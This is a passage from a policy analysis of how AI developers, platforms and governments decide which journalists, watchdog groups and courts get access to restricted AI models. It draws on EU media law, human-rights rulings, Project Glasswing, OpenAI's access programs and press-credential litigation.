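- is a media service provider, meaning that it publishes professionally and takes editorial responsibility (freelancers can qualify)
- meets the Act's rules on disclosing its ownership
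- is editorially independent of EU member states, political parties, other countries, and entities that other countries control or finance
- answers to a national media regulator, or follows the standards of a press council or similar body that the industry widely recognizes
- does not publish AI-generated content without human review or editorial control

The outlet also gives its legal name, its contact details and the contact details of the regulator or press council. The platform should present this as a checklist, with an electronic signature and a test to keep out bots. Supporting documents are optional, and the platform shouldn't reject an outlet for leaving them out.

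The platform then decides whether to accept the declaration. It may consider only the declared criteria, not whether it objects to the outlet's content. If it can't tell whether a regulator or press council covers the outlet, it must ask that body. If the body confirms that it does and the outlet meets the other criteria, the platform should accept the declaration immediately. Declarations are public, so fact-checkers and other groups can report false ones, and the platform should confirm such reports with the regulator or press council. If the platform rejects a declaration, it must give reasons, and the outlet can then go to mediation, an out-of-court dispute body, or court. These details are the European Commission's reading of the law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it with final authority.

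Outlets had trouble finding the form. *Lost and found* (Thomas Bergmann, 2026) reviewed the platforms for the European Broadcasting Union six months after the law took effect. Meta let an outlet declare all its Facebook and Instagram accounts at once by ticking boxes. YouTube accepted one account at a time, TikTok required a Word document by email, X used a Google form that required a Google account, and Snapchat had no way to declare accounts. In April, the Media Board (2026), which brings together the EU's national media regulators, urged platforms to set up the declaration function as soon as possible.

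It is hard to tell whether the protection works. Leonhard Pitz (2026), in *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt*, reported in September that Bergmann and the European Federation of Journalists thought platforms were still ignoring the rule, which TikTok denied. But when Pitz asked Bergmann, the federation and several German media bodies for a case in which a platform had deleted a registered outlet's content despite the law, none could name one. Platforms had just published their first figures, which Pitz considered incomplete. A platform that follows the procedure still makes the final decision about the post. Charis Papaevangelou and Max van Drunen (2026), in *Institutionalising platform dependence*, argue that the law may therefore strengthen the discretion it was supposed to limit.

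An AI company could still copy much of the procedure. A closed list of grounds, written reasons, confirmation by an outside body and a right to challenge a refusal would all be better than leaving the decision to the company alone. The criteria need more work. They require independence from governments and political parties but not from companies, so a news site that an AI developer owned and directed could truthfully declare itself independent under them. The condition about regulators and press councils also puts some reporters at a disadvantage because of where they live. Liberties, a European civil-rights group, told the Commission that in many southern and eastern EU countries such bodies are missing, dysfunctional or not independent, sometimes because the government has deliberately weakened them.

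### Civil-society organizations

Nonprofits also have an official status. In the United States, a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code must serve a purpose such as education or relief of the poor, and must not enrich insiders or support candidates for office. Renna's association had this status. A gatekeeper can use it to confirm that an organization legally exists and to find its officers and annual filings. But the status is weak evidence that the organization does watchdog work, since hospitals, churches and museums have it too, and OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. The public filings usually omit donors' names, which a gatekeeper would most like to know.

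Requiring charity status can also exclude obvious watchdogs. In 1981 an English court refused charity status to a trust set up by Amnesty International, ruling that trying to change the laws and decisions of foreign governments was a political purpose. In countries where the government controls registration, a group that criticizes the government may be unable to get any legal status.

The European Court of Human Rights uses a functional test instead. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), a human-rights group was studying how the police chose public defenders, the lawyers the state provides for suspects who have none. It asked police departments for the lawyers' names and the number of cases each had received, and two departments refused. The Court ruled that the refusal violated the group's freedom of expression. The European Convention on Human Rights gives no general right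 to see official information, the judges said, but such a right can arise depending on four things:

- the purpose of the request
- whether the information is of public interest
- the role of whoever is asking
- whether the information already exists and is available

The judges held that a group that draws attention to matters of public interest acts as a "social watchdog" and deserves protection similar to that of the press. They said academics, authors and popular bloggers may also act as watchdogs.

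The four questions adapt fairly well to AI. A gatekeeper could ask what the group wants to find out, whether the public has an interest in the answer, whether the group has published work of this kind, and whether access would produce the answer. But the judges were deciding about a list of lawyers, so they had no reason to ask whether the group could protect a dangerous tool from theft.

A group can also formally pass the test without being independent. Some governments set up nonprofits that look like critics but defend the government's record, and a company can do the same. A complete ban on money from governments or AI companies would exclude too many groups. Many honest human-rights groups rely on grants from foreign governments, and some AI safety researchers depend on donors who made their money in AI. Free access to a model is also a subsidy, so under a complete ban, accepting it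 would make a watchdog group ineligible.

It makes more sense to ask, for each project, whom the applicant is independent of. A think tank that gets a third of its budget from Anthropic may be able to investigate how a police force uses AI, but it should not test Anthropic's claims about Mythos. To judge independence, a gatekeeper needs to know who the main funders are, who appoints the board, and whether a funder can stop publication. When the funder is also the gatekeeper, as Anthropic would be here, someone else should make that judgment.

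### Courts and the people who appear in them

A court is much easier to identify. A law created it, the judges' names are public, and an official can confirm a request by phone at a published number. The doubtful cases are mostly of two kinds. Some bodies, such as private arbitrators and military commissions, do similar work under another name. Others are courts in countries where the government dictates the verdicts, which have full legal status but do little to check power.

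Judges rarely run forensic software. In a lawsuit, lawyers and experts would be the main users of a restricted model, and the two groups have different grounds for access.

Defense lawyers have a license that an AI company can look up. They also have a strong fairness argument for access. If the police used a restricted model to trace an attack to the defendant's computer, the defense can hardly test that conclusion with a model that refuses to discuss malware. But a law license doesn't show skill in computer security, so the lawyer will usually need to hire an expert. In US federal courts, a judge can authorize public money for one when the defendant can't pay.

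Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a witness can qualify as an expert through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, without holding a particular title. A judge may also appoint a neutral expert, and that appointment would give an AI company good evidence that the expert's work is real.

Being a party to a case should never be enough to qualify someone for direct use of a model with fewer safeguards. Anyone can become a litigant by filing a complaint, and some defendants are in court because they broke into a computer. A party without a lawyer could still benefit from such a model through an expert whom the judge appoints.

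The von Bulow case also offers a rule for assistants. Reynolds also claimed legal privilege, which keeps certain communications between lawyer and client from being demanded as evidence, saying she had worked as a "paralegal" for the defense. Timbers accepted that the privilege extends to secretaries, clerks and other aides who act for a lawyer, but Reynolds lost because she could not name any lawyer she had acted for. An AI company could likewise admit an aide or a hired analyst only if a named lawyer takes responsibility for that person.

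### Hard cases

The table applies four of these rules to applicants people disagree about. The status column assumes the rule requires a paid job in news or a press card. "Wrongly" means the rule leaves out someone who independently checks powerful organizations, or lets in someone who doesn't.

| Applicant | Status rule | Function rule (PRESS Act wording) | Article 18 declaration | Social watchdog test |
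|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer between commissions | Often excluded, wrongly | Admitted if the reporting is regular | Admitted if a regulator or press council covers the work | Admitted |
| Volunteer open-source investigators | Excluded, wrongly | Admitted | Doubtful, since the activity must be professional | Admitted |
| Broadcaster whose government controls the news | Admitted, wrongly | Admitted, wrongly | Excluded if it declares honestly | Probably excluded |
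| Partisan site | Admitted if it pays its writers | Admitted | Excluded if a party controls the editing | Usually admitted |
| Publisher of leaked files | Often excluded | Admitted, even if it edits nothing | Doubtful without editorial control | Probably admitted |
| Think tank funded by AI companies | Excluded, sometimes wrongly | Admitted if it publishes regularly, sometimes wrongly | Usually excluded, but a magazine it runs might pass | Usually admitted, sometimes wrongly |

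Open-source investigators use public photographs, satellite images and records to work out what happened at a place. Their methods are often more technical than a newspaper's, and they are among the most likely to have a real use for a restricted model. If the purpose of access is to check power, a status rule gives close to the worst possible result, because it excludes these investigators and admits every employee of a government propaganda channel who has a salary and a press card, as they all do. The press cards may come from the same government, which is one reason human-rights bodies object to states licensing journalists.

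The function rule, by contrast, admits nearly everyone who publishes regularly, so it needs a separate condition about independence. Article 18 has one, but it depends on an honest declaration, which a broadcaster that takes orders from a ministry is unlikely to make. Outsiders therefore have to be able to challenge the declaration. Public funding alone shouldn't count against a broadcaster, since many public broadcasters have legal protection from interference and regularly embarrass the governments that fund them.

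For a gatekeeper, a site's partisanship matters less than whether a party decides what it publishes. Cassidy noted that plenty of established magazines have a political point of view, and an opposition paper has a strong motive to investigate the people in power. Renna's seat on a party committee would justify a follow-up question, but it wouldn't by itself show that the party ran her blog.

Arguing about whether the leak publisher does journalism doesn't help a gatekeeper much. A group that publishes files in full on principle might also publish a working exploit in full, and a careless newspaper could leak one too. The gatekeeper can address this risk directly with a written condition on what users may do with dangerous outputs, and can refuse any group that won't accept it, whatever the group calls itself.

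New kinds of applicants will keep appearing. Voxeurop's *Influencers or journalists* reports that the EU's Digital Fairness Act defines an influencer only as someone who sells, so the definition doesn't fit YouTubers and streamers who report the news. They would count as journalists under the PRESS Act's wording, but most would not under a rule that depends on a press card.

### Looser definitions for safer tiers

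There is a good argument for loosening the definition as the access becomes less dangerous. EMMA and ENPA (2025), which represent European magazine and newspaper publishers, told the Commission they saw no risk in including all European publications in Article 18, because it offers "a structured procedure" and not a free pass. A fake outlet that qualifies gains a day's notice before a platform removes its post. A fake outlet that obtained subsidized use of a public model would get something it could have bought anyway. The loss would be mostly money, so a declaration with occasional checks is probably enough.

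For dangerous tiers, a gatekeeper can be stricter about who the named users are, what they plan to do and how well they protect the access, without narrowing the definition of a journalist. The risk depends much more on these factors than on job status. A staff job at an established newspaper is poor evidence that a reporter's laptop is secure or that the task requires an exploit. A rule that admitted only staff reporters would still admit propaganda channels and would exclude careful volunteers.

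So the definition should stay functional at every level, and the amount of proof required should increase with each level. Rabner's approach to shield-law claims already works roughly like this. Everyone has to meet the same three conditions, but some people can do so with a signed statement while others need a hearing. For less-restricted access, a staff job, press-council membership or certification by an independent body could replace part of the proof. An applicant without any of these could submit several years of published investigations instead.

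Functional tests, however, require judgment, which gives a hostile gatekeeper more room to decide that an unwelcome critic isn't doing real journalism. Status is harder to manipulate because somebody else conferred it. This risk is a reason to take the decision on eligibility away from the developer, or at least to limit it with Article 18's closed list and written reasons, but it doesn't justify excluding every freelancer.

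Access to logs and access through a managed service don't fit on a single scale from safe to dangerous. Reading the logs of a president's office doesn't enable anyone to write an exploit, but a front for a foreign government or a rival company could learn a great deal from them, so the check on independence should be as strict as for any tier. Checks on a managed service's customers can be light because they never use the model themselves. For example, an approved lab that checks phones for spyware could accept them from student papers and first-time bloggers with little more than proof of ownership.

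## When AI developers choose the recipients

A definition of "journalist" matters only if a gatekeeper has to apply it. The developers that first shared their strongest hacking models with outsiders did not need one, because they chose the recipients themselves and were looking for people who fix software.

### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its restricted Mythos models, and a program for sharing it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners. Nine are technology or security companies: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. The other two are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organizations that build or maintain critical software.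 It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million per organization if split evenly.

Many partners had already used the model for several weeks by then, so Anthropic had chosen its first recipients before the public knew there was any access to request. The announcement pointed only open-source maintainers to an application form. Four of the eleven named partners (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia) had also invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Any sensible list of companies whose software everyone depends on would include all four, so their selection doesn't show favoritism. But outsiders couldn't tell from the list whether Anthropic had chosen them for their importance or because of its relationship with them.

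Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organizations without access had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for it. Security companies had a commercial reason to lobby because two of their competitors, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, already had the model.

On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. It gave a clearer criterion this time: a successful attack on each partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Partners also had to meet security requirements. Anthropic said it had worked on the expansion with the US government, existing partners and others in the security industry, but did not say how much influence any of them had over the choice. It announced the expansion a day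 after filing confidentially to go public (BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

Anthropic declined to name the new recipients, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They included Samsung and NATO, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 9to5Mac (2026). Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) noted that the April list was also incomplete, citing an Axios report that CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from hackers, was missing from it.

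None of the publicly named members is a news organization, a court or a watchdog group. Most members are unnamed, so outsiders can't rule one out, but the criterion makes it unlikely because few newsrooms maintain code whose failure would affect 100 million people. Even a broadcaster admitted as a communications company would have received Mythos to secure its own systems, not to check Anthropic's claims about the model.

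When Anthropic introduced its three access tiers in October, it said that existing Glasswing members would move to the top tier, Specialized Access, so early members kept their advantage.

### Permission to talk about the findings

At first, the program's members could not freely tell outsiders what they had found. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that members had signed a nondisclosure agreement barring them from telling other organizations about critical flaws. He argued that a large hospital with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that use similar software. He also urged OpenAI to let users in its program share such information.

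Anthropic announced looser terms on May 18. *RELEASE* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, presents the change as a response to his letter, but the timing leaves that uncertain. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* says the change came on the day Gottheimer released the letter. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun telling partners about it the week before. The published letter is undated, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had received it by then. Anthropic also disputed his description, saying that there had never been a specific Glasswing nondisclosure agreement and that partners themselves had asked for confidentiality because they feared becoming targets.

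Under the new terms, members may generally reveal that they belong to the program. They may share findings, tools and code with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers, the media or the public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms, which usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw before it is made public. Reporters can now learn about Mythos from its users. But each member decides what to share, and a member that wants to keep its access has little reason to volunteer a finding that embarrasses Anthropic.

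### OpenAI's published criteria

A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI argued for a different method in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). The company said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity verification, which it would automate over time, and it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In a separate plan, described in TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*, OpenAI also rejected limiting such capabilities to a few selected organizations and proposed distributing some access through trusted intermediaries such as industry bodies and security vendors.

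In practice, OpenAI still chose who got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer requests. It gave access first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. It also set aside $10 million in credits for defensive work. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company wanted teams with a proven record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

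Objective criteria make it harder to accept one newspaper and arbitrarily refuse its rival. But OpenAI wrote the criteria, and requiring a record of fixing software excludes nearly every newsroom and court without anyone having to turn them down. The main advantage for an excluded group is that it can read the rule and publicly argue against it.

### Grants, credits and training

AI companies have given newsrooms and nonprofits substantial support through other programs, which offer money, discounts or training. None of the programs described here offers a model with reduced safeguards.

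| Program | What it provides | Who selects | Main criterion | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Journalism Project (from 2023) | $10 million and up to $8 million in credits from OpenAI, over two deals | The Project | Already one of the nonprofit newsrooms it supports | 31 newsrooms funded by July 2026 |
| Lenfest AI Collaborative (from 2024) | Up to $5 million and $5 million in credits from OpenAI and Microsoft | The Lenfest Institute | A proposed AI project; at first, membership in a group of independent metropolitan news organizations | Fellows in 11 newsrooms |
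| OpenAI's People-First AI Fund (2025) | $40.5 million in its first round | OpenAI's foundation | US charity of small or medium size | 208 nonprofits |
| Claude for Nonprofits (from 2025) | Discounts of up to 75 percent on Anthropic's team and enterprise plans | Anthropic | Nonprofit status | No fixed number |
| Google's Digital News Innovation Fund (from 2015) | €150 million | Google, with a council that included outsiders | A digital news project in Europe | More than 600 projects |

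The American Journalism Project raises money for nonprofit local news. OpenAI's *Partnership with American Journalism Project to support local news* announced that the Project would distribute grants to about ten of its newsrooms under the first deal. By July 2026 the number was 31, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), and the new deal will also give more newsrooms ChatGPT's enterprise products. The Project chooses among newsrooms it already supports, so OpenAI has little chance to favor a friendly editor, but OpenAI chose the Project and decides whether to renew the deal.

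The Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit in Philadelphia, used its program to place AI specialists in newsrooms. The first five newsrooms each got $500,000 to hire a specialist for two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024). All five were among the eight members of a group the institute runs for news organizations. One was The Philadelphia Inquirer, which the institute owns, so an intermediary can have interests of its own.

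The projects were mostly practical. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024) describes a chatbot for the Inquirer's archive, transcription and translation in Chicago, and help with advertising sales in Seattle. Unlike in its licensing deals, OpenAI did not get direct access to the newspapers' archives in return. The Lenfest Institute (2025) later added five organizations, including The Boston Globe's parent company and the investigative newsroom ProPublica. ProPublica said the institute and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded its two fellows. By July 2026 the program had placed fellows in 11 newsrooms, according to Glaser (2026) in *Solution Set*.

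OpenAI also worked with both organizations on the OpenAI Academy for News Organizations, a training site for journalists, editors and publishers. The site offers lessons, guides and examples from other newsrooms. Google has funded journalism for longer and on a larger scale. In 2018, after its European fund, it promised $300 million over three years for news projects around the world.

AI companies thus let journalism organizations choose who gets their funding, but still decide themselves who gets access to their most dangerous capabilities. There is a safety reason for this, since misuse of those capabilities could harm other people, while a newsroom that wastes a grant harms nobody else. But these funding programs show that a developer can fund an institution's use of AI without picking each recipient.

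### How a developer could use the choice

A developer that picks its own overseers could pick friendly ones. For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed the researcher access programs of six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and interviewed outside researchers. They concluded that control of the programs lets developers favor research that matches their own priorities or threatens their business less. The selection processes may also lack the staff or openness needed to earn trust.

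The report describes what developers can do and what researchers worry about. It doesn't count how many critical projects a developer rejected, which would require seeing the rejected applications. It also predates Glasswing and the current verification programs, so some of its details no longer apply.

Recipients may also censor themselves. Suppose a watchdog group has spent a year building its work around Mythos and then finds that Anthropic exaggerated a safety result. The group could lose its access if it publishes the finding, so it might write a milder report. Anthropic wouldn't need to threaten the group, which already knows that Anthropic decides whether to renew its access. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers could suspend researchers' accounts for tests that broke the terms of service, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process.

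A developer can also weaken access without withdrawing it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, the model passed some requests to an older, weaker one. Users were notified of the switch except in cases of suspected distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. According to Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible two days after the release. A tester who didn't know about such a switch could publish results for the wrong model.

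Even members of Congress depend on what a developer chooses to show them. In September 2026, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to Anthropic about its assurance that its safeguards would have prevented the behavior seen in three incidents. He complained that nobody outside the company could evaluate that assurance while it withheld the logs (Casar, 2026).

### What technology companies have done to critics

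The clearest case of a company cutting off its overseers is Facebook's treatment of the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that studied political advertising on the platform. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw, and the researchers used these copies to find political ads that Facebook had failed to label. Facebook told the researchers to stop in October 2020, and they refused. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also ended their access to its official data tools. Laura Edelson, one of the project's leaders, said more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project also lost access to it.

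Facebook said the extension violated users' privacy and cited an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Two days later, a senior FTC official wrote that the order did not stop Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Mozilla had reviewed the extension's code and found that it respected users' privacy. Privacy may have been part of Facebook's motive, but the company was judging a dispute about research that embarrassed it, and its decision took effect before anyone else could review it.

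CrowdTangle showed which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook bought it in 2016 and let newsrooms and researchers use it for free. Journalists used it to show that right-wing commentators often had the most popular links on Facebook. Executives fairly objected that the tool measured reactions and comments, not how many people saw a post. The company, by then called Meta, closed CrowdTangle in August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. Its replacement has more data in some respects, but it is for academic and nonprofit researchers, so most commercial newsrooms lost access.

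Meta closed the whole service, so a promise never to remove users for what they publish would not have helped reporters. Newsrooms that want to rely on a restricted model would need a promise that also covers closure, such as a minimum notice period.

OpenAI's conduct towards its critics in 2025 is weaker evidence. While Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to change its corporate structure, the company's lawyers subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, demanding documents about their funding and their communications about OpenAI. One group, Encode, had filed a brief on Musk's side, and OpenAI said it wanted to know whether he was behind its critics. Encode denied that he funded it. Its lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had also demanded his private messages about a California AI safety law, which had little to do with Musk. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, another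 of the groups, said OpenAI had in effect demanded a list of every journalist and congressional office he had spoken to about the restructuring.

The subpoenas show that OpenAI was willing to put small groups to considerable expense and to ask for contacts that a watchdog would want to keep confidential. But any party to a lawsuit may seek evidence, and these groups didn't depend on OpenAI for access to anything, so the subpoenas don't show that the company would use access to control critics.

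It is harder to tell whether money from technology companies changes what newsrooms publish. For *Google, the Media Patron* (2020), Alexander Fanta and Ingo Dachwitz interviewed managers and journalists at German media companies about Google's grants. They found no sign that Google had tried to influence particular articles, but some journalists worried about self-censorship. Interviews are a poor way to detect self-censorship because people may not notice it or admit it. A better test would compare the coverage of funded and unfunded newsrooms before and after the grants.

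OpenAI's grants haven't prevented all critical coverage. Axios published its article calling the company a kingmaker while OpenAI was helping to pay for Axios's local editions, under a deal that Axios says leaves it editorially independent. But a large outlet with many sources of income can risk annoying a funder. Losing access to a restricted model could also hurt a newsroom more than losing a grant, because it can look for another donor but may have no other source for the model.

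### The developers' case for choosing

Anthropic can reply that nobody else was in a position to choose the recipients in April. Its model, Mythos, had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Most of the flaws were still unpatched, so each extra recipient was another possible source of a leak. Anthropic later said it expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards. A committee that took half a year to agree on criteria could have used up that head start. Within about two months, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The Stimson Center, which opposes restricted access as a long-term policy, grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

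Developers also know better than outsiders what a model can do without its safeguards, and they have the most to lose if an approved user causes harm, because they could face lawsuits, new regulation and the loss of customers. This second argument is weaker where a company passes the cost on, as OpenAI does when it makes business users cover claims that result from their breaches.

These are good reasons for a developer to decide quickly which software makers should get a dangerous model first, and to refuse applicants with poor security, but much weaker reasons for letting it choose who checks its claims. Anthropic's knowledge of Mythos doesn't help it judge whether a newspaper is independent of Anthropic. Speed also matters less, because a reporter or a court can usually wait a few weeks for a decision, while a hospital with unpatched software cannot. In April, Anthropic suggested that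 an independent body might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing, but it did not propose letting that body decide who gets Anthropic's models.

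## When governments choose the recipients

Governments were choosing among journalists long before AI companies began restricting access to their models. Briefing rooms and presidential planes have limited seats, so someone must decide which reporters get them. The usual method is accreditation, which lets a reporter into a particular place and leaves everyone else free to report from outside. Licensing goes further by barring anyone without a license from working as a journalist.

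Access to a restricted AI model is scarce because each user takes up computing power and adds some risk of misuse. A government that limits the number of users for those reasons is doing much the same as a press office that has too few seats for reporters. But whoever assigns the seats can also exclude reporters who ask awkward questions, a problem courts have dealt with for decades.

### Legal limits on licensing and accreditation

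The UN Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the main treaty on civil and political rights, said in its 2011 General Comment 34 that general state systems for registering or licensing journalists violate the treaty. The committee accepts accreditation only where journalists need privileged access to certain places or events, and officials must apply objective criteria without discriminating.

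The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had taken a similar view of licensing in 1985. Costa Rica required journalists to belong to a professional association, and its courts had convicted an American reporter, Stephen Schmidt, of working without membership. The judges said a state cannot reserve journalism for an association's members. Supporters had compared the rule to licensing for doctors and lawyers, but the judges answered that journalism, unlike those professions, consists of exercising a freedom that belongs to everyone.

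Neither text stops a government from choosing who uses a restricted model, since reporters without access can still investigate and publish. The choice would look more like licensing if reporters came to need such a model for serious work on cyberattacks or AI companies.

American law has the most detailed rules on how officials must choose who gets access. Schroeder (2026), in *Testing the Legal Limits of Press Access*, recounts the case of Robert Sherrill, a Washington correspondent for *The Nation*. The White House refused him a press pass in 1966 without telling him why. Years later, he learned through a freedom-of-information request that officials considered him a security risk because of an arrest for assault in Florida.

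In *Sherrill v. Knight* (1977), a federal appeals court ruled that a White House that opens press facilities may not turn reporters away arbitrarily or "for less than compelling reasons". It must publish a meaningful standard, tell rejected applicants why they were refused, let them respond, and put its decision in writing. The judges found the phrase "reasons of security" too vague, but a standard based on serious physical danger to the president or his family would have been specific enough, without a long list of criteria.

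This rule covers rooms that the government owns. Anthropic owns Mythos, and the First Amendment binds only the government, so a newspaper that Anthropic turned down could not sue the company under it. The newspaper might have a case if officials had pushed Anthropic into refusing. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. But the newspaper would have to prove the coercion, which is hard when companies and officials negotiate in private.

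### How the Pentagon replaced its press corps

For decades a reporter could get a Pentagon credential with a letter from an employer and a background check. In October 2025 the Defense Department brought in new rules, and The New York Times sued. *The New York Times Company v. Department of Defense* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes in detail how the rules worked.

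Under a vague criterion, the department could deny, revoke or refuse to renew the credential of anyone it judged "a security or safety risk". Asking for information that the department had not approved for release counted as a sign of risk, even if the information wasn't classified. The department recognizes 113 categories of sensitive but unclassified information, and a reporter cannot know before asking a question whether the answer will fall into one of them.

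Officials also kept wide discretion to decide whether a reporter who received unauthorized information counted as a risk, and whether a reporter who counted as a risk would lose the credential. When the activist Laura Loomer, a Trump supporter with a new credential, publicly asked for tips, the department called her tip line constitutionally permissible. But it said The Washington Post's tip line broke the rules because it targeted military personnel and department employees.

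The department then told reporters to sign a statement that they understood the policy or lose their credentials. Most refused, including those from Fox News and Newsmax, and handed in their badges. This let the department replace almost its whole press corps without expelling any reporter over a story. It filled their places with people who had expressed support for the administration, such as Mike Lindell, the head of a pillow company, who promised to make the department "proud" of his coverage.

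Judge Paul Friedman ruled in March 2026 that the policy was unconstitutionally vague and discriminated by viewpoint. The department had argued that the policy couldn't be biased because conservative outlets had also refused to sign it. Friedman replied that it favored outlets willing to publish only what the department's leaders liked, whatever the outlets' politics. He ordered the department to return the credentials of seven Times reporters.

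According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal judge* (2026), the department responded with an interim policy that closed the reporters' workspace, and Friedman ruled on April 9 that the policy used "slightly different language to achieve the same unconstitutional result". On April 27 an appeals panel allowed the department to require escorts for journalists while the case continued. CBS News' *Pentagon can require reporters to be escorted during appeal process, judges rule* notes that the panel was divided and the decision was not final. The majority relied on the Pentagon's assurance that it would not use the escort rule to keep credentialed reporters out. Judge Michelle Childs dissented, saying reporters could hardly verify sources with an escort nearby, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The New York Times had won its case, but its reporters had not regained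 the access they had before October 2025.

### Who fills the president's press pool

The White House gives passes to a large group of reporters, and a much smaller "pool" follows the president into the Oval Office and onto Air Force One. In February 2025, the White House barred the Associated Press (AP) from these smaller spaces because the news agency kept using the name "Gulf of Mexico" after Trump renamed the gulf. Later that month, the White House also began choosing the pool's members itself, taking over that role from the White House Correspondents' Association, which represents the reporters, according to an order from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025).

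In April 2025, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled for the AP, holding that a government that opens its doors to some journalists cannot shut out others because of their viewpoints. In June, appeals judges suspended his order by two votes to one, which allowed the president to exclude journalists from the Oval Office and similar spaces because of their editorial decisions (Bloomberg Law, *Court Rules Trump Can Exclude Journalists From Oval Office*, 2025). The full court left the suspension in place in July. One of its judges wrote that the suspension set no precedent and "did not purport to resolve the appeal's merits" (Roberts, 2025). The court scheduled argument on the appeal itself for November 24, 2025.

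In September 2026 the administration went further and revoked the passes of reporters from CNN, MS NOW and Politico, calling them a threat to national security. Judge Timothy Kelly temporarily restored their access within a week. On October 13 he issued an order that lasts until the case goes to trial, finding that the ban violated both free speech and due process, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Court delivers second stinging blow to White House press ban*.

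Kelly wrote that the government offered "little to back up" its security claim, and he found that Trump's public comments about the outlets' coverage showed a likelier motive. If Trump had said nothing and an official had cited security instead, the reporters would have had much less evidence to show the judge. After Kelly's first order, the administration barred CNN and Politico from the pool on trips outside Washington, where the suspension in the AP case gives it more freedom. When the major networks briefly stopped all pool coverage in protest, the Justice Department opened an antitrust investigation into them.

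Access to restricted AI models could resemble either the press pool or the ordinary press pass. If officials picked a handful of organizations to try an unreleased model, they could argue that the list is like the pool and that they may choose whomever they like. A standing program open to any qualified applicant would be more like the press pass, for which *Sherrill* requires officials to state a standard and give reasons for a denial. The fewer places a program has, the weaker a rejected newsroom's legal position probably is.

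### Registration, foreign money and delay

Watchdog groups often depend on an official status too, and several governments have used that status against them. In 2012 Russia began requiring nonprofits to register as "foreign agents" if they received any foreign money and engaged in "political activity", which covered almost any attempt to influence public policy. From 2014 the justice ministry could add groups to the register on its own initiative. One of the first it added was Ecodefence, an environmental group that had campaigned against a nuclear power plant. Registered groups had to label their publications, undergo extra audits and pay heavy fines for mistakes. Courts could dissolve them for repeated violations.

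Ecodefence and 72 other groups challenged Russia's foreign agents law at the European Court of Human Rights. In June 2022, nine years after the first groups complained, the court ruled that the law violated freedom of association, partly because groups could not predict what would count as political activity or foreign funding. By then Russia had dissolved some of the groups and left the Council of Europe, the court's parent organization. It refused to carry out the judgment.

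Georgia's 2024 law had a more exact test, but a clear criterion does not protect watchdogs if the government picks one they are bound to fail. Nonprofits and media outlets had to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power" if they got more than 20 percent of their income from abroad. Few local donors will pay for investigations of the government, so the rule fell mainly on the government's critics. In 2025 parliament added a foreign-agents law with prison sentences, and it also required foreign donors to get the government's consent before awarding a grant.

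In India, a nonprofit needs a license to receive foreign money and must renew it every five years, so even an approved group has a reason to be careful. The government has canceled more than 20,000 of these licenses, many because groups had not filed their annual returns. Other cancellations look more political. In 2024, the government canceled the license of the Centre for Policy Research, a leading think tank. The center said officials had treated the policy reports on its website as current-affairs programming, which groups may not pay for with foreign money.

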